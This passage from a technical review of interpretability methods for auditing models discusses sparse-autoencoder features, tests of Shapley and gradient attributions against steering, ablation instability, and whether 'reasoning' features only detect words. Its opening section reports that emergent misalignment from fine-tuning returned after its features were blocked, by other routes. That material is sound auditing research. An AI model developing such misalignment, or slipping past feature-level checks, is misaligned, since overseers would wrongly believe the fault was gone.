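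This is better evidence than steering that the features cause much of the misalignment, because misalignment mostly fails to develop without them. However, it can also develop by other routes. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer, misalignment gradually returned even under a strong penalty. It also returned when they froze all the layers after the blocked one, so those layers did not need to change. They searched again and found other features in the same layer that could steer the model, and blocking both sets kept misalignment lower. A developer who blocked the first 20 features and saw misalignment disappear could easily have concluded too early that the cause was gone.

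Both 2026 studies chose their features by changes in activity, so they provide little evidence about the accuracy of the December attribution scores. But they suggest that an auditor should expect that several features can produce the same fault.

Wang and colleagues describe their study as a relatively straightforward audit. They already knew what the misbehaviour was, a grader could recognise it easily, and the fine-tuning was brief and narrow, so the relevant features were likely to stand out. Longer or broader training might change the model too much for the same dictionary to work. OpenAI's summary calls steering a "blunt instrument", because steering strong enough to cause misalignment sometimes makes answers incoherent or ends them abruptly.

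Finding an unknown fault would be harder. Wang and colleagues ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, without the questions that reveal misalignment. The toxic persona feature ranked 58th and the three main sarcasm features were all in the top 75, so someone reading the list might have noticed them. But confirming that they mattered would still have required a test that brings out the misbehaviour. The attribution method has the same limitation, because it needs bad answers to compare with good ones.

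## Shapley values of internal features tested by intervention

OpenAI's researchers used attribution to shortlist features and steering to check the shortlist. They found that some high-scoring features have strong effects, but did not show whether higher scores generally mean larger effects. Xie and Al-Moubayed tested this by scoring a dictionary's features with Shapley values and comparing the scores with the effects of changing those features. They used a research system, GPT-2 Small, on one-sentence film reviews.

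### How the experiment worked

The dictionary has 32,768 features and covers layer 7 of GPT-2 Small. Xie and Al-Moubayed recorded the features at the last token of each review and trained two probes to use them to predict whether the review was positive. The linear probe gives each feature a fixed weight. The nonlinear probe is a small network that uses only the 116 features that have a non-zero weight in the linear probe and are active in at least 5% of reviews. The linear probe classified 76% of reviews correctly, and the nonlinear probe 74%.

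The researchers then scored the features with SHAP, integrated gradients, and gradient times input, which multiplies a feature's distance from its baseline by the probe's slope at the actual input. They also tried scoring the features by the probe's weights alone.

A feature's real effect is the change in GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word when the feature is set to zero or raised slightly during a run. Importance is the rank correlation between the sizes of the scores and the sizes of these effects, and direction is the rank correlation with the signs included. A method can succeed at one and fail at the other. For the dosing policy, it might correctly identify a feature as important but report that the feature raised the dose when it actually lowered it.

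### Agreement without accuracy

With the nonlinear probe, the three attribution methods largely agreed. Their rankings correlated at 0.42 for SHAP and gradient times input, 0.62 for SHAP and integrated gradients, and 0.80 for the two gradient methods. The rankings matched the measured effects much less well. The table gives the correlations for all 116 features when the researchers steered at the last token. An asterisk marks correlations that remained significant after correction for multiple testing.

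| Probe | Score | Importance | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP and both gradient methods | 0.26* | −0.05 |
| Linear | Probe weights | 0.10 | 0.41* |
| Nonlinear | SHAP | 0.28* | −0.16 |
| Nonlinear | Integrated gradients | 0.28* | −0.05 |
| Nonlinear | Gradient times input | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Nonlinear | Probe weights | −0.01 | no sign available |

A correlation of 0.28 accounts for about 8% of the variation in ranks. With 116 features, its 95% interval runs from roughly 0.10 to 0.44, so the relationship is probably real, but a list sorted by SHAP would misrank many features. None of the attribution methods reliably predicted direction.

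The methods agree because all three combine a feature's distance from its baseline with some measure of the same probe's slope. If the probe uses a feature that GPT-2 does not, all three will still assign it credit. An auditor who finds that several such methods agree has therefore learned little about whether they are right.

Xie and Al-Moubayed report that four of eight tests survived correction for the linear probe. Only two of those four results are distinct, because the three attribution methods are identical for a linear score. One is that attribution predicts importance, and the other is that probe weights predict direction. The duplicates don't affect the significance of either, because the correction multiplies a p-value by the number of tests and divides by its rank, which gives 8/4 with the duplicates and the equal ratio 4/2 without them.

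The match also depends on which tokens the researchers steered. When they changed a feature at every token instead of only the last, SHAP's importance correlation for the nonlinear probe fell to 0.21, and none of the seven tests for that probe passed. The attributions describe only the last token, so they were not meant to predict the effects of steering at other tokens.

### Why averaging loses the sign

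The scores in the table are averages over 2,000 reviews, which makes the failure on direction less surprising. For the linear probe, the average score of feature $j$ is

$$\Phi_j=w_j\,(\bar{x}_j^{\text{reviews}}-\bar{x}_j^{\text{baseline}}),$$

where $w_j$ is its weight and the bars denote its mean activity in the 2,000 reviews and in 100 baseline reviews. Both sets are random samples from the same collection, so the two means differ only by chance. The sign of $\Phi_j$ is therefore close to random, even if the probe and GPT-2 use the feature in exactly the same way.

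Beechey and colleagues' proof that a policy's Shapley values average to zero relies on the same cancellation. Probe weights keep their sign, which is consistent with their better result on direction. The averages can still provide some information about importance, because chance differences tend to be larger for features that vary more.

A feature's attribution does not measure how much the prediction would change if the feature rose by one unit. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists the belief that it does among misreadings found in published papers. In the patient with $a=3$, falling pressure has an attribution of 4, but raising it by one unit would add only 2 to the prediction.

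### Ten random draws

Xie and Al-Moubayed also ran a smaller version of the test on 20 randomly chosen features and repeated it with ten different draws. None of the 80 tests for the linear probe or the 70 for the nonlinear probe survived correction across all the draws. They conclude that one draw of 20 features is not enough to support a claim of faithfulness.

The result is weaker evidence against the correlations for all 116 features. With 20 features, a correlation has to exceed about 0.45 to be significant even before correction, so these tests would usually miss a true correlation of 0.26, which was SHAP's average importance correlation for the linear probe over the ten draws. Single draws were misleading. The original draw gave −0.08 for the linear probe and −0.30 for the nonlinear probe, whose average over the ten draws was 0.19.

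### Scores for one review and average scores

An auditor investigating one decision would normally use the attributions for that case instead of an average. To compare the two, Xie and Al-Moubayed took 100 reviews and, in each, ablated the 20 features with the largest scores for that review and the 20 with the largest average scores.

The single-review scores initially had a much higher importance correlation than the averages (0.41 versus −0.27 with the linear probe), but the comparison favors them because they reflect which features are on. Many features with high average scores are off in any given review, and setting an inactive feature to zero changes nothing. An example with four invented features shows how misleading the comparison can be.

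| Feature | State | Effect of ablation | Single-case score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | on | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | on | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| C | off | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| D | off | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The single-case scores have a rank correlation of 0.78 with the effects, compared with −0.74 for the averages. However, the single-case scores reverse the order of the two active features, which the averages rank correctly.

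When Xie and Al-Moubayed kept only the active features, the advantage disappeared. The linear probe's importance correlations were 0.20 for single reviews and 0.29 for averages, a difference that could be due to chance. The nonlinear probe's correlations were clearly better for averages (0.37) than for single reviews (0.08).

Single-review scores remained better than average scores at predicting direction, with correlations of 0.14 against −0.31 for the linear probe and 0.09 against −0.44 for the nonlinear one. Xie and Al-Moubayed treat this advantage as one of their two firm findings. Most of the gap, however, comes from the average scores pointing the wrong way. All 100 reviews also share one set of averages, so a few signs that came out wrong by chance would count against the averages repeatedly. The very small p-values are calculated as if the reviews were independent, so they probably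 overstate the evidence. Single-review scores are the better choice for predicting direction, but their correlations are too low to rely on.

### Added and deleted words

Nobody knows which features should matter in ordinary reviews, so a low correlation could mean that the attributions are wrong or that the test is too insensitive to detect a match. Xie and Al-Moubayed therefore made pairs of sentences with a known difference. For deletions, they took reviews containing exactly one word from a list of positive and negative words and removed that word. For insertions, they added a clause such as "it was wonderful" to the end of a neutral sentence.

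They then tested whether attribution could pick out the features whose activity had changed. The AUROC here is the chance that a changed feature scores higher than a randomly chosen other feature.

| Edit | GPT-2's preference moved as expected | AUROC, single-case SHAP | AUROC, average scores | AUROC, probe weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 70% | 0.792 | 0.792 | 0.610 |
| Deletion | 77% | 0.520 | 0.509 | 0.503 |

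SHAP recovered the inserted sentiment well but did little better than guessing on deletions, even though deletions affected GPT-2's output slightly more often. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads its effect over many features, each of which changes too little to detect.

Position could also explain the difference. The added clause always comes at the end, where the researchers read the features, while the deleted word can be anywhere in the review. An insertion also adds several words, while a deletion removes only one. A fairer comparison would reverse the insertion pairs, treating the sentence with the clause as the original and scoring the sentence without it. If the AUROC stayed near 0.79, position would be the more likely cause. If it fell to about 0.5, the problem would be the absence itself.

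In the insertion test, average scores did exactly as well as single-case SHAP, even though they are the same for every review and so contain no information about a particular edit. Both may mainly pick out features that respond to sentiment in general rather than to the particular edit.

### Why a policy did not act

Missing information is a practical problem because auditors often need to explain inaction, such as a dose that stayed the same while a patient got worse. An active feature that held the dose down will have a negative attribution, but if the policy lacked a signal that would have raised the dose, the attributions for that patient may not show what was missing.

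In the dosing policy, a patient with $a=1$ and $b=1$ scores 3, and the recommendation is "keep". Both features equal the group average, so both Shapley values are zero and don't explain the recommendation. For a more useful explanation, the auditor can use as the baseline a similar patient whose dose the policy did raise, such as one with $a=3$ and $b=1$. Falling pressure then contributes $2(1-3)=-4$, which is the whole difference between the two scores. The earlier steering example confirms this, since fixing $a$ at 3 changed this patient's recommendation to "raise".

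Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, propose a related remedy for image classifiers. A network may recognise an Irish setter partly because the picture contains no snout typical of another breed, but attribution on that picture cannot highlight the missing snout. Hesse and colleagues therefore also compute the attribution for "Irish setter" on pictures of other dogs, where the wrong kind of snout gets a negative score. They warn that attributions are noisy, so a negative score does not prove that the network uses the snout's absence.

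An auditor could do the same with a policy by explaining the score for "raise the dose" in patients who did not get a higher dose. Ablation alone would not be enough, because removing a feature that is already off has no effect. Xie and Al-Moubayed therefore caution against reading a null result as evidence that no feature is responsible.

### Explaining a probe instead of the model

The main weakness of the experiment is that the attributions and the interventions concern different systems. The Shapley values explain a probe's prediction of whether a review is positive. The interventions measure whether GPT-2 assigns a higher probability to "wonderful" than to "awful" as the next word. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this design because they wanted to know whether the features affect the language model. But a low correlation between the two could mean that SHAP describes the probe correctly and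 the probe uses different information from GPT-2.

Results from Guo and colleagues suggest that the probe is a large part of the problem. They tested four language models, including GPT-2, on tasks such as naming capitals and finding antonyms. When an ablation had any effect, a linear probe correctly predicted its direction in 17 to 35% of cases, while the gradient of the model's own output did so in over 90%. The probe scored below half partly because a prediction of no change counted as wrong. Many features are active only at earlier positions, so a probe that reads the last position predicts no change when researchers remove them. In GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, the probe missed 29 to 37% of the selected features for this reason. This should matter less in Xie and Al-Moubayed's main test, which steers at the last token and uses only features that are sometimes active there.

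The choice of score also changes which feature an auditor would investigate first. Guo and colleagues compared three scores for finding the candidate feature with the largest effect when steered at its highest recorded activation. The model's gradient ranked that feature first in 16 of 28 cases, a statistical discovery score in 3, and the probe's coefficient in 1.

Researchers could explain GPT-2's output directly with Shapley values by using the version of the formula that Zheng and Raskutti wrote for dictionary features. The 116 features form about $8\times10^{34}$ subsets, so the calculation would need sampling. Redundant features would still make the Shapley values disagree with the results of ablating one feature at a time.

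The measured effects are also noisy. GPT-2's preference moved in the wrong direction in 23% of deletions and 30% of insertions, which would lower the correlation for any scoring method. Xie and Al-Moubayed also set the steering strength using a different measure, a probe at layer 11. A classifier that used only a list of sentiment words got 63% of reviews right, compared with 76% for the probe on features, so the task involves more than spotting words. Still, GPT-2 Small dates from 2019, and the study covers one layer, one dictionary and one task. Its results are a good reason to test attributions before relying on them, but we can't infer from them how accurate attributions would be for a treatment policy or a current language model.

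### Different ablations pick different features

So far, we have treated the measured effects as ground truth, but they also depend on the choice of intervention. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness relative to a stated set of interventions and a margin of error, and adds that the model's training should have included such changes. Most models' training never included activations with one feature set to zero.

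Delisle and Tan (2026) found a case where which features look important depends on the kind of ablation used (*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*). In many language models, a few extremely large activations put most of the variance along one direction. In the middle of GPT-2, this direction accounts for 97% of the variance. A dictionary that keeps only the $k$ strongest features can rebuild it from many different combinations of features.

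Much of the damage from ablating a feature can come from how the dictionary divided up the activation. Suppose the activation is $(10,0)$. Two features with directions $(0.5,0.87)$ and $(0.5,-0.87)$, each at strength 10, rebuild it exactly because their second components cancel. Ablating the first feature leaves $(5,-8.7)$. This halves the activation's main component and adds a large second component where there was none. The resulting damage makes the feature look important, but another training run might use a different pair of features.

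Delisle and Tan trained several dictionaries on GPT-2 and ranked the features by how much ablating each one harmed the model's predictions. On average, 47% of all features had a close match in another run. For the 50 most important features, that share depended on the type of ablation.

| How the feature's activity was replaced | Top 50 features found again |
|---|---|
| Zero | 5.5% |
| The feature's average | 4.0% |
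| Random values from its usual range, including zeros | 4.0% |
| Random non-zero values, only where the feature was on | 83.0% |

Keeping a feature on probably preserves part of the cancellation. That makes the last method the safest for GPT-2, but it isn't a general solution, since it recovered only 27.5% in the larger Pythia-1.4B. Attribution scores had the same problem. With integrated gradients, 7% of GPT-2's top features recurred.

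A simple repair that required no retraining worked better. Delisle and Tan excluded features that point partly along the dominant direction, and the share for GPT-2 under zero-ablation rose to 77.5%. The corrected ranking also improved interventions in Pythia-1.4B, where copying the activity of five top features from another sentence switched the model between "is" and "are" as intended in 31.9% of tests, up from none. Rankings were already stable in two Gemma models, where the dominant direction is weaker.

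Xie and Al-Moubayed's dictionary comes from a set of dictionaries that rescale each activation before encoding it. Delisle and Tan found that this rescaling nearly removes the distortion in reconstruction scores, though it may not make importance rankings stable.

Ablation and steering can also give different results for the same feature. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) built a toy model in which the correct directions are known. The model represents some pairs of quantities as opposite directions along the same line. If a dictionary has only one feature for such a pair, the feature turns on for one quantity and stays off for the other. When only the other quantity is present, ablating the feature does nothing, but steering against the feature's direction strongly changes that quantity. In a well-trained dictionary, 2 of the 22 features that matched a true direction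 had no ablation effect, compared with 17 of 22 in a poor one. Bal also found one such feature among seven in GPT-2, a sample too small to estimate how common they are.

Conclusions from interventions also depend on which output researchers measure. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) examines features that are active on only one token. Setting them to zero significantly lowered that token's score in 178 of 208 conditions, but 96 to 98% of the time the token's rank among all possible next tokens recovered to within a factor of two of its original value. An auditor could conclude from the scores that the features are necessary, or from the ranks that they are nearly irrelevant. The results also differed between families of dictionaries trained on the same model.

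### Features close to the cutoff

Auditors can trace a feature's influence through several layers with an attribution graph, which uses the first-order approximation to estimate how much each feature in one layer affects each feature in the next. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) found that these graphs often fail for dictionaries that keep only the $k$ strongest features, because a tiny change can alter which features are kept.

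If a dictionary keeps only the feature with the highest encoder score, and feature B scores 5.1 while feature C scores 4.9, then B is on and C is off. An intervention in the previous layer raises C's score by 0.3, to 5.2. This small change in one score cuts B's activation from 5.1 to 0 and raises C's from 0 to 5.2. An ordinary attribution graph does not capture the switch because it holds the set of active features fixed.

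In five public pairs of dictionaries, setting one feature to zero changed which features were active in the next layer in 74 to 89% of cases. For the main pair, from the small model Pythia-70M, the graph's median error was 74% of the size of the true change. Li reduced it to 12% by adding the predicted changes to all the scores and then selecting the strongest features again. The ordinary graph had an error of 7.5% for a dictionary without a fixed number of active features, so the error comes mainly from the cutoff that fixes this number.

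The improved method predicted the features more accurately than the ordinary graph, but it predicted the model's behaviour less accurately. Li put the predicted features back into Pythia-70M and measured its preference for the verb form that agrees with the subject. The average error was 0.285 with the improved method, 0.146 with the ordinary graph, and 0.237 when predicting no change. When features switch on and off, the dictionary's reconstruction changes more than the model's activation does. In the model, a change in the part that the dictionary fails to reconstruct cancels the excess, but Li's test held that part fixed.

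When removing one feature switches off another, the second feature may have been barely above the cutoff, and losing it may have little effect on the output. The auditor should therefore report how close it was to the cutoff and measure the effect on the output separately. Running the model again is often the simplest way to find out which features changed. Li found that this took 2.9 milliseconds for 48 interventions on a graphics processor, compared with 10.3 milliseconds for the improved graph.

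## Features labelled as reasoning that respond to words

A feature can strongly affect a model and still be mislabelled. The risk is especially high for labels such as "self-correction" or "planning", which describe something a model does over many steps. Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, often use the same few words, such as "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively", when they change course. A feature that is active at those moments could represent the change of course or only the word.

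### Choosing features by vocabulary

In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) looked for reasoning features in DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, an openly available model, and tested it on maths and science questions. They first compared DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning with ordinary worked solutions to the same problems. They took the words that were much more common in the reasoning, removed those that are frequent in books, and kept ten that express doubt, exploration or reflection.

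They then scored all 65,536 features in a dictionary for layer 19:

$$\text{ReasonScore}_i=p_i\,H_i^{0.7}-q_i .$$

Here $p_i$ is feature $i$'s share of all feature activity near the ten words (from two tokens before a word to three tokens after it), and $q_i$ is its share everywhere else. $H_i$ is 0 if the feature is active near only one of the words and 1 if it is equally active near all ten. Three invented features show how the score works.

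| Active near | $p_i$ | $H_i$ | $q_i$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten words equally | 0.40% | 1 | 0.10% | 0.30% |
| Two of the words equally | 0.40% | 0.30 | 0.10% | 0.07% |
| "Wait" only | 0.40% | 0 | 0.10% | −0.10% |

The score filters out features that detect a single word, but it gives the maximum value to a feature that detects the whole vocabulary, even if that feature has nothing to do with reasoning.

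Galichin and colleagues kept the 200 highest-scoring features and read examples of the text that activates each one. They judged that 46 tracked uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

### Steering towards the features

The researchers tested the 46 features by steering the model towards each one at twice its highest recorded strength. On MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, nine features raised accuracy by at least half a point, 29 had little effect or lowered it by up to 2 points, and eight lowered it by up to 4. They then tested the best nine, plus one that shortened the reasoning, on three benchmarks, counting the majority answer from four attempts. The table shows accuracy in per cent for four of these ten features.

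| Feature steered | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | Tokens of reasoning on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3 | 93.2 | 50.0 | 3,900 |
| 4395 | 56.7 | 95.4 | 52.0 | 4,100 |
| 16778 | 56.7 | 94.0 | 51.0 | 4,700 |
| 61104 | 66.7 | 95.0 | 53.0 | 3,600 |
| 3942 | 56.7 | 93.0 | 46.5 | 3,400 |

The paper's abstract reports a 2.2% gain in performance and 20.5% longer reasoning, but these two MATH-500 figures come from different features. Feature 4395 raised accuracy by 2.2 points, and feature 16778 lengthened the reasoning by 20.5%. Feature 61104 had the largest gain on AIME while making the reasoning slightly shorter on all three benchmarks, so longer reasoning cannot be the only cause of the improvement.

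The gain on MATH-500 is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the features for their performance on that benchmark. AIME has only 30 problems, so the 13.4-point gain there amounts to four problems. Six features raised the scores on all three benchmarks, which is more persuasive. But all six comparisons use the same unsteered scores, so an unlucky baseline would make every feature look better. Steering equally hard towards random features would be a useful control.

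### Searching for the features in the base model

Galichin and colleagues also looked for the features in Llama-3.1-8B, the base model before reasoning training. They trained a dictionary on the base model with ordinary text, then continued training it with reasoning text, the reasoning model, or both. They counted a feature as present if some direction in the new dictionary had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it.

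| Model | Text | Share of the 46 features found |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Ordinary | 0% |
| Base | Reasoning | 4% |
| Reasoning | Ordinary | 0% |
| Reasoning | Reasoning | 51–60% |

The 4% figure is the best evidence that the features are more than word detectors. The base model processed the same kind of text, with the same words, so it would probably have simple detectors for them too.

However, the 46 features came from a dictionary trained on the reasoning model with reasoning text, so the comparison favoured the last row. Reasoning training may also have rotated the direction that represents a word, and Galichin and colleagues acknowledge that their threshold could miss a rotated feature. They could check this by searching the base model's dictionary for features active on the same words, whatever their direction.

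### Why sparsity may favour words

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, argue that the sparsity penalty itself can favour words over reasoning. They describe an activation during reasoning as

$$h=a\,v_1+b\,g ,$$

where $v_1$ is the direction of a recurring cue such as "wait". The vector $g$ stands for everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to the next, such as the phrasing and the division into steps. It is spread at random over $k-1$ other directions and has an average squared length of 1. The dictionary is ideal, with exactly these $k$ directions, all at right angles.

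The sparsity penalty lowers the strength of each direction by $\lambda/2$ and sets anything smaller than that to zero. Suppose $a=b=1$ and $\lambda=0.5$, so the cutoff is 0.25. The cue drops from 1 to 0.75 and keeps 56% of its squared length. If the varying part is spread over 100 directions, its typical strength in each is only 0.1, and nearly all of it disappears. On average it keeps 0.24% of its squared length, compared with 42% if it were spread over only four directions. In general, the average squared length that survives is at most

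$$b^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u},\qquad u=\frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b},$$

which shrinks very quickly as the number of directions grows.

The argument assumes that reasoning has no stable direction of its own. If every instance of backtracking shared one direction, the dictionary would keep it as easily as it keeps the direction for the word "wait". The mathematics therefore shows how a dictionary could lose the reasoning and keep the words, but it doesn't show that real dictionaries do this. Ma and colleagues describe the theory's value as motivational.

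### Inserting a few words into ordinary text

Ma and colleagues began with features that are much more active on written reasoning than on general text. In most configurations, they took the 100 features with the largest difference and found the tokens on which each feature was most active. They then inserted three of these tokens, or a few short phrases, into ordinary 64-token passages and measured how much the feature's activity rose.

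Cohen's $d$ measures the rise as the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. An effect counts as small from 0.2, medium from 0.5 and large from 0.8. If activity followed a bell curve, a passage with inserted words would score higher than one without them 56% of the time at $d=0.2$, and 71% of the time at $d=0.8$. An effect of 0.2 is therefore weak evidence that a feature is mainly a word detector.

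Ma and colleagues tested 22 configurations, which differ in the model, layer, reasoning dataset or method of ranking features. In the 14 main configurations, inserting a few words had at least a small effect on 45 to 90% of the features and a large effect on 23 to 66%. Across all 22, the range for at least a small effect was 43 to 96%. In two older models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, only 1 to 8% of the features showed a large effect, so the strength of the effect depends heavily on the model.

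The tests included the dictionary that Galichin and colleagues trained. With maths problems as the reasoning text, 77% of the 100 selected features responded to inserted words, and 46% of the 100 showed large effects. With general questions, the figures were 59% and 25%. But Ma and colleagues selected their own features from this dictionary, so these percentages do not apply to the 46 features with reasoning names.

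The two reasoning datasets also led to quite different selections. In the Gemma-3 models, the top 100 features for maths problems and the top 100 for general questions shared only 11 to 32. A general reasoning feature should appear in both lists. The small overlap is consistent with many features responding to the style or subject of one dataset, though the two datasets may also require different kinds of reasoning.

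### Counterexamples written by a language model

Features that did not respond to inserted words went on to a harder test, with at most 20 from each configuration. Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model, received examples of text that activated a feature and proposed what the feature might detect. It then wrote two kinds of counterexample:

- passages without reasoning that should activate the feature, which counted if they reached half its highest recorded activity;
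- paraphrases of reasoning that should leave the feature off, which counted if activity stayed below 5% of that maximum.

Gemini had up to ten rounds, with five passages of each kind per round, and could stop after three successes of each kind. It also made the final judgment on whether each feature was a genuine reasoning feature. None of the 248 features from the main configurations qualified, and neither did any of the 117 from three other models.

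Feature 4010 in Gemma-3-4B passed the insertion test but failed this one. It is active in explanations of simple sums that begin "First, I need to". In Gemini's tests, it was equally active when text about wiping a table followed the phrase. When Gemini rewrote a calculation about lost stamps without the phrase, the feature was inactive. The feature probably passed the insertion test only because the inserted fragments were shorter than the phrase it detects. So a feature's lack of response to a few inserted words is poor evidence that it detects reasoning.

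No feature passed both tests. To pass both, feature 4010 would have had to stay active on the rewritten stamp calculation and inactive on text about someone wiping a table.

Other verdicts are more debatable. Feature 14872 responds to first-person planning, and one of the passages used as evidence against its label describes someone assembling a bookshelf, working out which board goes at the bottom and looking for the pre-drilled holes. Ma and colleagues count this as text without reasoning, but working out how to assemble furniture is a kind of reasoning. Some paraphrases have the opposite problem and contain no visible reasoning. One for feature 491 only states that context helps AI systems interpret users, so a real planning feature could reasonably be inactive on it.

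The procedure may also be too strict for any feature to pass. With up to 50 attempts at each kind of counterexample, Gemini might find three for almost any name. Running the same procedure on features with well-established meanings, such as a particular subject or language, would show how often it rejects a good name.

### Two steering experiments that do not conflict

Ma and colleagues also steered Gemma-3-12B towards the three features with the largest difference on maths reasoning. The unsteered model scored 26.7% on AIME and 37.9% on GPQA Diamond.

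| Feature steered | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

The abstract describes the changes as minimal, but steering two of the features cut the GPQA score by nearly half or more. Both scores are below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the steering may have disrupted the model's ability to answer at all. If so, the scores are weak evidence of what the features represent.

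Ma and colleagues' results don't contradict the gains that Galichin and colleagues found in DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B. The two groups used different models and different features. Galichin and colleagues had screened their features for good performance and tuned the steering strength on a small sample, while Ma and colleagues tested a single strength on three features they had not screened this way.

### Can a word feature take part in reasoning?

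The two groups mostly test separate claims. Steering tests whether the model's answers depend on a feature, while inserted words and paraphrases test whether the feature's label is right.

A feature that responds to words can affect reasoning. A language model generates text based on what it has already written, so once it has written "wait", the word influences every later step. A feature that makes the model write "wait", or signals that it has, could determine whether the model checks its answer. Galichin and colleagues report that removing the words confirmed their functional role. Ma and colleagues also accept that words can be a genuine part of how reasoning is expressed.

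Their best reply is that the feature might only trigger the word, while the rest of the network does the reconsidering. They cite Muennighoff and colleagues, who raised benchmark scores with simple changes to a model's wording and output length. An auditor would also gain little from a feature that only detects "wait", since the word is already in the transcript. Labelling such a feature "self-correction" would make the audit sound more informative than it is.

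This is a good objection to the feature's name but not to its causal role. If writing "wait" leads a model to find its mistake, a feature that controls whether the model writes the word helps it find the mistake. Researchers could steer towards the feature while preventing the model from writing any of the ten words. If accuracy still rises, the feature does more than trigger them. They could also insert the words by hand without steering, to see whether that alone gives the same gain.

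Until someone runs such tests, "active around words of doubt" is a safer name than "uncertainty" for a feature such as 61104. Its gain on AIME came with slightly shorter reasoning, which suggests it may do more than add hesitation, but four extra problems are too few to establish this.

### Moving features between runs

Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, tried to move reasoning from one run of a model to another. They ran two small research models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-2.8B, on school maths problems, once with three worked examples before the problem and once with the problem alone. They then copied the values of selected features from the run with examples into the run without them and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct answer.

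In the larger model, copying two features raised the log-probability of the correct answer by more than 3.2, making it about 25 times as likely. In the smaller model, copying features had no reliable benefit and often made the correct answer less likely. Chen and colleagues conclude that worked examples produce useful internal features, but only in a large enough model.

Copying random features often worked better than copying the ones that differed most between the two runs. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that useful information is spread over many features, which would fit the argument about sparsity. Ma and colleagues also allow that reasoning may be spread this way. But if the choice of features hardly matters, the gain may have little to do with what the features represent. Encoding and decoding the activation without copying any features would show how much of the gain comes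 from the dictionary itself.

Chen and colleagues trained a separate dictionary for each kind of prompt, but their formula copies values between features with the same index. Unless a single dictionary encoded both runs, the copied values would be assigned to unrelated directions, which could also explain why random features did so well.

The experiment also takes the features from the last token of the prompt, before the model has written any reasoning about the problem. The copied features could carry information about the format, such as that a number should come next. A prompt with worked examples from an unrelated subject that also end in numbers would help test this. If copying features from that prompt raised the probability of the correct answer just as much, the gain would not be evidence of mathematical reasoning.

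### Evidence that would justify the name

A convincing test would change the reasoning while keeping the words the same. Suppose a language model calculates a drug dose in writing, and an auditor thinks one of its features detects arithmetic errors. The auditor can plant an error in the working, such as "70 kg at 2 mg per kg comes to 160 mg", and compare this with the same text with the correct figure, 140 mg. Neither version contains "wait" or any similar word.

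If the feature represents the error, it should become more active after the wrong figure, before the model writes a response. It should do the same for other errors and wordings, and stay off when somebody writes "wait" for an unrelated reason. The auditor can then set the feature to its average value and count how often the model still corrects the dose. Changing random features by the same amount should make much less difference.

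The last step is to insert "wait" by hand after the error, both with and without the ablation. Different results would justify different names.

| Result | Justified description |
|---|---|
| The feature is active on "wait" in any text | Detects the word |
| Ablation prevents the correction, but inserting "wait" restores it | Helps to trigger the word |
| Ablation still reduces corrections after "wait" is inserted | Takes part in the correction beyond triggering the word |
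| The feature also responds to planted errors in many wordings, before any reply | Represents the error and helps to correct it |

If no single feature passes, the auditor can run the same tests on a group of features chosen in advance. The auditor should also check that a random dictionary does not produce equally convincing features. Galichin et al. have since studied this control.

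## Random dictionaries and repeated training as controls

A list of well-named features can look convincing for reasons that have little to do with the policy. An auditor should therefore check whether a random dictionary, or one from a second training run, would have supported an equally convincing explanation. Researchers have tried both controls, mostly on openly available language models rather than deployed policies.

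### Dictionaries with random parts

Several of the researchers who had named reasoning features in DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B later tested the method itself. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B with three versions that each kept part of their random starting state while the rest was trained on the same data.

- With a frozen decoder, every feature keeps a random direction, and only the encoder learns when to switch it on.
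- With a soft-frozen decoder, the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.
- With a frozen encoder, random weights decide what each feature responds to, and only the thresholds and directions learn.

The table shows results for one type of dictionary. Probing measures the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the best one or five features for a concept, such as a text's language. Guessing gives 0.5. Causal editing copies feature values from "Tokyo" into "Paris". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French, and the score averages success on these two goals.

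| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The claim in the paper's abstract that the baselines match trained dictionaries is based on the best baseline for each score. No single baseline does well on all of them. Across two models and two types of dictionary, trained dictionaries scored significantly higher in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

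An edit that changes nothing also gets an editing score of about 0.5, because it leaves all the other facts intact. In Llama-3-8B, one frozen dictionary explained none of the variance and still scored 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the trained one. The frozen decoder's 0.554 is therefore not much better than the score for an edit that changes nothing.

The soft-frozen decoder does match the trained dictionary on editing, but it is less random than it sounds. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given true direction has almost no chance of lying within the permitted distance of any random start. However, a feature can still move part of the way. If $r$ is its random start and $t$ a useful direction at right angles to it, the feature can settle at

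$$d=0.8\,r+0.6\,t,$$

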